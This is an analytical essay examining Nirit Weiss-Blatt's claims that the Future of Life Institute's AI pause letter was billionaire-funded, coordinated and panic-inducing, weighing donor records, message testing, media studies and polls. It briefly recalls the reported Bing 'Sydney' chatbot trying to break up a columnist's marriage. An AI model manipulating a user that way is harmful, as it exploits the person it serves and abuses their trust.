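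It is also doubtful that Buterin's gift was EA money. Weiss-Blatt describes the whole $1.6 billion as coming "from the Effective Altruism movement", and his gift is about two-fifths of it. Some effective altruists did urge him to give away his windfall, though they were unsure whether they had made any difference. Around the same time, he gave $54 million to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that the movement favours, but also $330 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which funds research on ageing. Open Philanthropy, the movement's main institution, has given FLI only $1.9 million, according to the EA Forum. Buterin shares the movement's concern about x-risk, and it is reasonable to count him as a donor to that cause, but there is no sign that his tokens came from a common fund, as calling them the movement's money suggests.

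### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited her research in a post on X about what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) that Sacks attributed Americans' distrust of AI to $1 billion of "propaganda money" from EA billionaires, rather than to anything AI does. Sacks supported this with a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States.

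Sacks's claim that the payments changed public opinion goes well beyond what Weiss-Blatt's research can support. She had studied who funds whom, mapping hundreds of organisations and tracing much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. To show an effect on opinion, Sacks would need something like a comparison between people who had seen the campaigns and people who had not. China and the United States differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, so comparing public opinion in the two countries cannot isolate the effect of EA grants.

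A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied to Roytburg that much of its work rests on the belief that science and technology have greatly improved human lives. The spokesperson said that AI had enormous potential but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on them. This answers the accusation that Open Philanthropy is hostile to technology, but not Weiss-Blatt's point about the concentration of funding, in which she had named it as by far the largest donor.

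Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a well-known blog about EA, gave a better answer. He told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI "are not the ones the billionaires talk about" and that they worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. He offered no survey of his own, but if he is right, a campaign about extinction is a poor explanation for the distrust Sacks wanted to explain.

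Adelstein also thought the field "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt believed. Weiss-Blatt calls it top-down, with no grassroots. They may both be partly right, because organisations can depend on the same few donors without taking orders from them or coordinating with each other. A list of grants can establish the dependence, but establishing coordination would require other evidence, such as shared plans or instructions.

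### What funding can prove

Weiss-Blatt's readers could draw several conclusions from all this money, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The easiest claim to support is that money buys reach. ControlAI, another group that campaigns on x-risk, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and the first months of 2026. One paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million, and a SciShow episode it sponsored got 1.8 million, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. These figures don't show whether viewers changed their minds, but most of them would probably never have come across ControlAI's message without the payments. Weiss-Blatt pointed out in Techdirt that Open Philanthropy had given more than $7.5 million to the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt and about $4.3 million to another, Rational Animations. She also noted that FLI partly funds the advocacy of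 Tristan Harris, the technology critic.

FLI has moved in the same direction. Its spending on marketing and communications rose from just under $1 million in 2023 to $5.8 million in 2025. But this explanation fits the pause letter less well. The letter came out in 2023, when that spending was at its lowest for the period, and reporters covered it because of who had signed it and what FLI had asked for. Buterin's gift of tokens very likely paid the salaries of most of the people who wrote and promoted the letter, since FLI had four employees in 2021 and a payroll of $2.6 million in 2023, with almost no new donations in between.

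There is much less evidence that donors told FLI what to write. Musk signed the letter, but Tegmark denied that Musk had any part in drafting it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page for 2025, Buterin "has no formal or informal role in our decision-making". FLI has an interest in saying so, but Buterin agrees. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reports that he said his donation did not involve him in FLI's policy decisions. He also criticised how FLI had used it. Malwa wrote that Buterin had backed FLI for its broad plan to reduce several kinds of existential risk, and feared that its later political and cultural campaigning on AI could lead to "authoritarian" outcomes. He would have had little reason to criticise the campaign publicly if he had directed it.

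Tallinn is the exception. He has given money to FLI and has sat on its board from the beginning. FLI used to name him as the one donor who influenced its positions, and it now adds that he is one of five directors and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. As a founder and director, he may well have had a say in FLI's decision to call for a pause, but nobody has produced evidence that he used his donations to get his way.

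Buterin's complaint points to a different problem from the one Weiss-Blatt described. His gift came without conditions, which FLI presents as a guarantee of its independence, but this also meant that its largest donor could only object when FLI turned to politics. FLI now depends on a foundation that its own founders set up and have helped to govern, and it does not need the approval of a wide membership or of many small donors. A critic concerned about unelected people shaping AI policy could reasonably object to this arrangement, particularly as FLI used the same argument against technology executives in the letter.

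FLI's funding can't show that the letter's claims are false. Adelstein wrote about Sacks that if some wealthy people agree that a risk is serious, that "isn't an argument against it". Whether anyone can control a very capable AI system depends on the system, not on who funded FLI. The arguments on Weiss-Blatt's side also have to be judged on their merits, even though Sacks worked in venture capital and she quoted a Meta employee against the letter.

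Funding matters when readers cannot check a claim themselves and must rely on experts. If the same few donors pay for many of the researchers who warn about extinction, a hundred such warnings are weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones. The donors may have corrupted no one and simply picked people who already agreed with them, but the warnings would still not be independent. Weiss-Blatt's maps of the field are useful for examining this, and she has counted the dollars and the organisations. But she would also need to show how many of the experts who signed the letter, or who gave high odds of catastrophe in surveys, had received money from these donors, and she has not done so.

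## Was the letter part of a campaign that spread panic?

Weiss-Blatt's third charge is about the letter's effect on the press, the public and lawmakers. In her full account, published in Techdirt in December 2023, she argued that each alarming event made the next one more likely.

### From Sydney to the Senate

The chain of events begins in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told reporters that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Most of them did not believe him. Early articles about ChatGPT covered topics such as cheating at school. Then, in February 2023, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published his conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, the "Sydney tried to break up my marriage" story. Weiss-Blatt calls it a turning point, after which news outlets competed to print the most outlandish claims.

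The pause letter followed in March, and Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* came days later. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *TIME* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover in June. By Weiss-Blatt's account, doomsday theories flooded the opinion pages, and politicians then invited the people behind those theories to speak. Tegmark took part in a Senate forum on AI, and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, proposed a global "kill switch" to the House of Lords.

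Weiss-Blatt has the order of events right, but the order doesn't show how much the letter contributed. She had already described a "current panic" on 1 March, so by her own account the letter can only have added to it. Some of the journalists she interviewed also explained the extreme coverage more simply. One told her in Freethink that AI could do far more than Facebook ever could, and that people grasp this intuitively.

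### Panic as a product

Weiss-Blatt uses the term "Panic-as-a-Business" to explain why some people keep raising the alarm. In the Playbook she accused Altman of using fear to sell OpenAI's products, but she thought worse of people who make their living by selling fear itself. Her two examples were Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology.

Later that April she applied the phrase to "The AI Dilemma", a lecture by Harris and Aza Raskin. She said the two men frightened people with monstrous AI and dubious survey statistics, and distracted them from the real issues. The main statistic, that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction, appears to come from the survey that FLI cited in its policy paper. According to The Daily Beast's *The social media panic mongers have pivoted to AI*, the journalist Kara Swisher challenged Harris on the statistic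 because it came from a single question in a survey that had not been peer reviewed, a complaint that also applies to FLI.

The Playbook, in Techdirt, ends with a test for spotting a "doomer". Six of the criteria are Weiss-Blatt's own, and the last is Thierer's. A doomer:

- makes up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity
- has no evidence for them
- has seen or read too much science fiction
- says that AI's godlike power means it must be stopped
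- thinks that only he and a few "chosen ones" can stop it
- wants frightened people to support his work, preferably with money
- ignores trade-offs

Weiss-Blatt counted someone as a doomer only if they met all seven criteria. She wrote that Harris and Yudkowsky did, but that the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had asked on Twitter whether his fear of misinformation made him a doomer, did not. Marcus was a prominent signatory of the pause letter, so by her own test someone could support the pause without being a doomer. She never applied the test to FLI.

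The list would be hard to use in research. Nobody can measure whether a person has read too much science fiction, and the second criterion assumes the answer to the main dispute. The list also doesn't distinguish a fraud from a sincere campaigner, since almost every charity that works on a danger calls it serious and asks for money. To show that someone runs a business in panic, Weiss-Blatt would need evidence that they exaggerate what they believe or that their warnings change with their income, and the Playbook contains neither.

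### Message testing and "messaging cohesion"

Weiss-Blatt has better evidence of coordination. In "The AI Panic Campaign" she described how two groups, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory, surveyed people to find the wording that best convinced them AI could cause extinction. According to the summary in Ben's Bites, the groups compared results by age, gender and politics, and found that "dangerous AI" worked better on Republicans and "superintelligent AI" on Democrats. They also sent governments proposals for strict rules, such as a ban on training above a certain amount of computation, and hoped to influence the British summit on AI safety. Both groups were deliberately trying to persuade particular audiences, but neither group is FLI, and their tests are not evidence of how FLI wrote its letter.

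FLI's grant to Harris's organisation is more direct evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Center for Humane Technology* (2023) gives the amount as $500,000 and the purpose as "AI-related policy work and messaging cohesion within the AI xrisk community". Weiss-Blatt quoted this correctly in her April 2026 article on the documentary *The AI Doc*, and objected that the film presented Harris as midway between doomers and enthusiasts. She was right that viewers should have known about the grant.

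The grant is weak evidence about the letter, however. FLI published the page on 19 October 2023, almost seven months after the letter came out, and the Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* doesn't list a month for the award. FLI doesn't mention the letter in either place. Harris signed the letter, according to The Daily Beast, but so did many people without FLI grants.

The wording shows that FLI wanted people who warn about x-risk to sound more alike and was willing to pay for it. It also suggests that they did not yet sound alike, which does not fit well with the "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" that Weiss-Blatt described that December. In the same year, FLI gave general support to the Center for AI Safety, which connects the sponsors of the two open letters. Weiss-Blatt missed this link when she named only Open Philanthropy as the center's funder. FLI again gives no month, so the money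 may have come after the extinction statement.

Publishing an open letter and recruiting famous signatories is ordinary advocacy. Testing slogans and paying for a consistent message is coordinated messaging, which political parties and companies also do. Manufactured alarm would be worse, because it means spreading a fear that the campaigners know to be false or inflated. Andrew Ng made a similar distinction in *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, which credits Weiss-Blatt's newsletter for pointing him to a large British message-testing study. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find what will turn it against AI. The evidence shows that FLI engaged in coordinated messaging, but nobody has shown that its staff did not believe what they wrote.

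Coordination has since become easier to see. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) announced $250,000 in May 2026 for a project to "engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media". The Philadelphia Inquirer described an event in Berkeley where people who normally make videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on warning their audiences about rogue AI. *The AI Doc* is a rare case where the influence can be traced from start to finish. Its producers said that Harris approached them after ChatGPT came out, and that his lecture "The AI Dilemma" led them to make their next project about AI. Harris gave the lecture in March 2023, shortly before the letter came out, but Weiss-Blatt does not link the two in her account of the film. The storytelling grant and the Berkeley event came about three years later, and FLI publishes its grants on its website.

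### What the newspapers printed

The charge is easier to check with a definition of panic from media research. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, list five marks of a moral panic: growing concern, hostility towards the supposed cause, broad agreement about the threat, exaggeration of the threat, and a sudden eruption. They gathered 2,056 Dutch news articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and repeatedly surveyed a Dutch panel. They found no clear sign of a panic in either the news or the panel. Reading more of the coverage did not ultimately change what people thought ChatGPT would do to society. The study is the most direct test of Weiss-Blatt's charge because it covers the months before and after the pause letter, although worry about ChatGPT in the Netherlands differs from fear of extinction in the United States.

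English-language coverage did become more alarming. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, published from six months before ChatGPT's launch to six months after. The monthly number of articles rose from 132 to 842. The share with some language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and words of warning became up to three times as common. Two people read 400 of the sentences about danger. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the sentences from before the launch and 64% of those from after it, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%.

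This increase came partly from specific worries such as fraud and partly from vague threats, whose share of the sentences roughly doubled. The rise in vague threats fits Weiss-Blatt's complaint well. But Ryazanov and colleagues divided their articles at ChatGPT's launch, so their later period covers about four months before the letter and two months after it. They can't separate the letter's effect from the chatbot's, and they don't claim to have shown what caused the change.

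Weiss-Blatt was particularly worried that scaremongering had spread from the tabloids to prestigious outlets. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) measured something close to this by scoring 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers over the same twelve months for "AI anxiety", meaning the portrayal of AI as an alien force beyond human control. The average score rose by about 61% in regional papers but fell by about 7% in national ones, which included *The New York Times*. The national result is the opposite of what she described, though an average can hide a few very frightening front pages, and headlines are only part of an article.

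Extinction takes up a small part of the coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) reports that existential risks made up 6.7% of North American news coverage of AI risks and 9% of European coverage, whereas risks to society made up 50.9% in North America. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading American dailies were mostly cautious and wrote more about present uses than speculative futures. Interest in the subject also predates the letter. A blogger at the University of Nottingham searched English-language news on AI and existential risk and found over 2,000 articles since 2005, with a marked rise from around 2017. Weiss-Blatt's statement that x-risk "took over" media coverage in 2023 is therefore too strong.

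Weiss-Blatt reviewed ten studies of AI coverage in 2026. According to Reletter's listing of her newsletter, *AI PANIC*, she objected that the studies miss the organised work of creators and influencers. That is a fair criticism of research on newspapers, and someone should study the videos these people make. But it does not help her case about 2023, which she built largely on the *New York Times* and *TIME*.

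### A public that did not panic

FLI wanted to show that the public shared its fears. In September 2023, its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) cited polls in which Americans preferred a slowdown and 80% did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. Tallinn called the response to the letter "mindblowing". But the pollsters did not ask whether the letter had changed anyone's mind, and a person can want slower development or a new regulator without panicking.

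Weiss-Blatt has herself reported that the public is hard to frighten. In a 2026 newsletter piece headed "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings", she wrote that years of talk about human extinction had failed to resonate. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) likewise found that existential risk was the weakest theme for getting them to act. It attributes this to people avoiding thoughts of death, misjudging exponential growth, and struggling to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* also reports that most people kept their views after reading that AI might automate many jobs as early as 2026.

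Political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested her claim about distraction by showing different accounts of AI to more than 10,000 people. Participants worried more about job loss, bias and disinformation than about future catastrophe, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. Those worries persisted even after people had read apocalyptic warnings, SciTechDaily reports. This is strong evidence that campaigners don't make ordinary people forget present harms, though they may still take up journalists' time or lawmakers' attention.

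*Paper Summary*, on an experiment with American and Dutch participants, reports that news items about x-risk did raise awareness. In a pilot study by Wilson, who wants more such warnings, 52% of readers became moderately or much more concerned after reading a three-minute article. But concern right after reading is very different from lasting fear or political action, and Wilson also complained that major media had mostly stopped discussing x-risk since the extinction statement.

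Weiss-Blatt wrote in 2023 of "out-of-control panic", but later wrote that the warnings had failed. Both can be true only if the panic was outside the general public, or if she means that campaigners tried to cause one. The second reading fits her evidence best. It also points to a different criticism of the campaigners, which she raised in 2026 when she described a shift in their messages. If people who mainly fear extinction talk about jobs because jobs test better, their audience doesn't learn what they mainly want to prevent.

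A few people have reacted to the warnings in frightening ways. In December 2025 Weiss-Blatt wrote about a co-founder of Stop AI, a small protest group, whose colleagues said he had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a member. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices for fear that he might attack staff. Weiss-Blatt blamed doomer rhetoric, and it is reasonable to ask how such language might affect an unstable person. But she also reported that Stop AI, unlike most of the field, had received no money from the EA billionaires, so the case does little to support her account of a well-funded campaign.

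In 2026 the alarm has come increasingly from inside AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, drew a huge audience in September with his warning about extinction. Fortune (2026) counted his case as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from leading laboratories since 2023, and said the public support from Anthropic's own researchers set it apart. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Millions of views would not amount to a panic, because people also share posts out of curiosity or scorn. Weiss-Blatt's explanation of Altman, that fear advertises a company's power, might apply to some of the executives who signed in July, but it is a strained explanation of why over a thousand employees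 wanted help slowing down their own industry.

### Did lawmakers panic?

In September 2023 FLI said its letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It listed what had happened since, including hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. Both FLI and Weiss-Blatt have reasons to think the letter mattered a great deal, because FLI wants to show success and Weiss-Blatt wants to show harm. Marcus was less impressed, and said in a statement in the same press release, "No new laws have passed." In March 2024 Aguirre cited "a flurry of regulatory activity", but he did not say how much of it the letter had caused.

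The clearest case of a politician repeating the warnings involves the other open letter. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that a speech to the European Parliament echoed the Center for AI Safety's words about extinction. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, gave the speech. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, she went on to praise voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed, and a few months later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. AlgorithmWatch concludes that talk of extinction helped the industry avoid regulation, whereas Weiss-Blatt thinks it led to extreme regulation. They can't both be right about its main effect, and neither shows what von der Leyen would have done without the warnings. Although she repeated them, a panicking politician would not have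 pushed for weaker rules.

### When alarm is the right response

Many of the letter's supporters would accept that they were trying to alarm people. Bengio said in FLI's press release that the "groundswell of alarm" was "the correct reaction". Russell compared humanity to someone who gets an email from a superior alien civilisation warning that it is on its way, and sends back an out-of-office reply. Laws, who wrote about the extinction statement for the *Columbia Journalism Review*, thought journalists might all have to get used to covering AI as an existential question.

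If the danger is real, almost everything Weiss-Blatt describes is defensible. People who believe in the danger should warn the public, agree on a message and test which wording gets attention, and they may need to raise money. A real danger would not excuse bad statistics or hidden motives, and she can criticise those without settling how big the risk is. But "panic" means fear out of proportion to the danger, and she can't show that by counting grants, headlines or slogans.

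For that she needs an argument that the risk is small, or that the warnings do more harm than they could prevent even if the risk is substantial. She has begun to look for one. In 2026, under the heading "The Weak Foundations of AI Doomsday", her newsletter covered a review by Bareis and colleagues of the tacit assumptions in 81 papers on existential risk from AI. If those assumptions are weak, the case that AI threatens extinction is unproven. But the danger could still be large, so she would also have to show why the chance is low enough to ignore.
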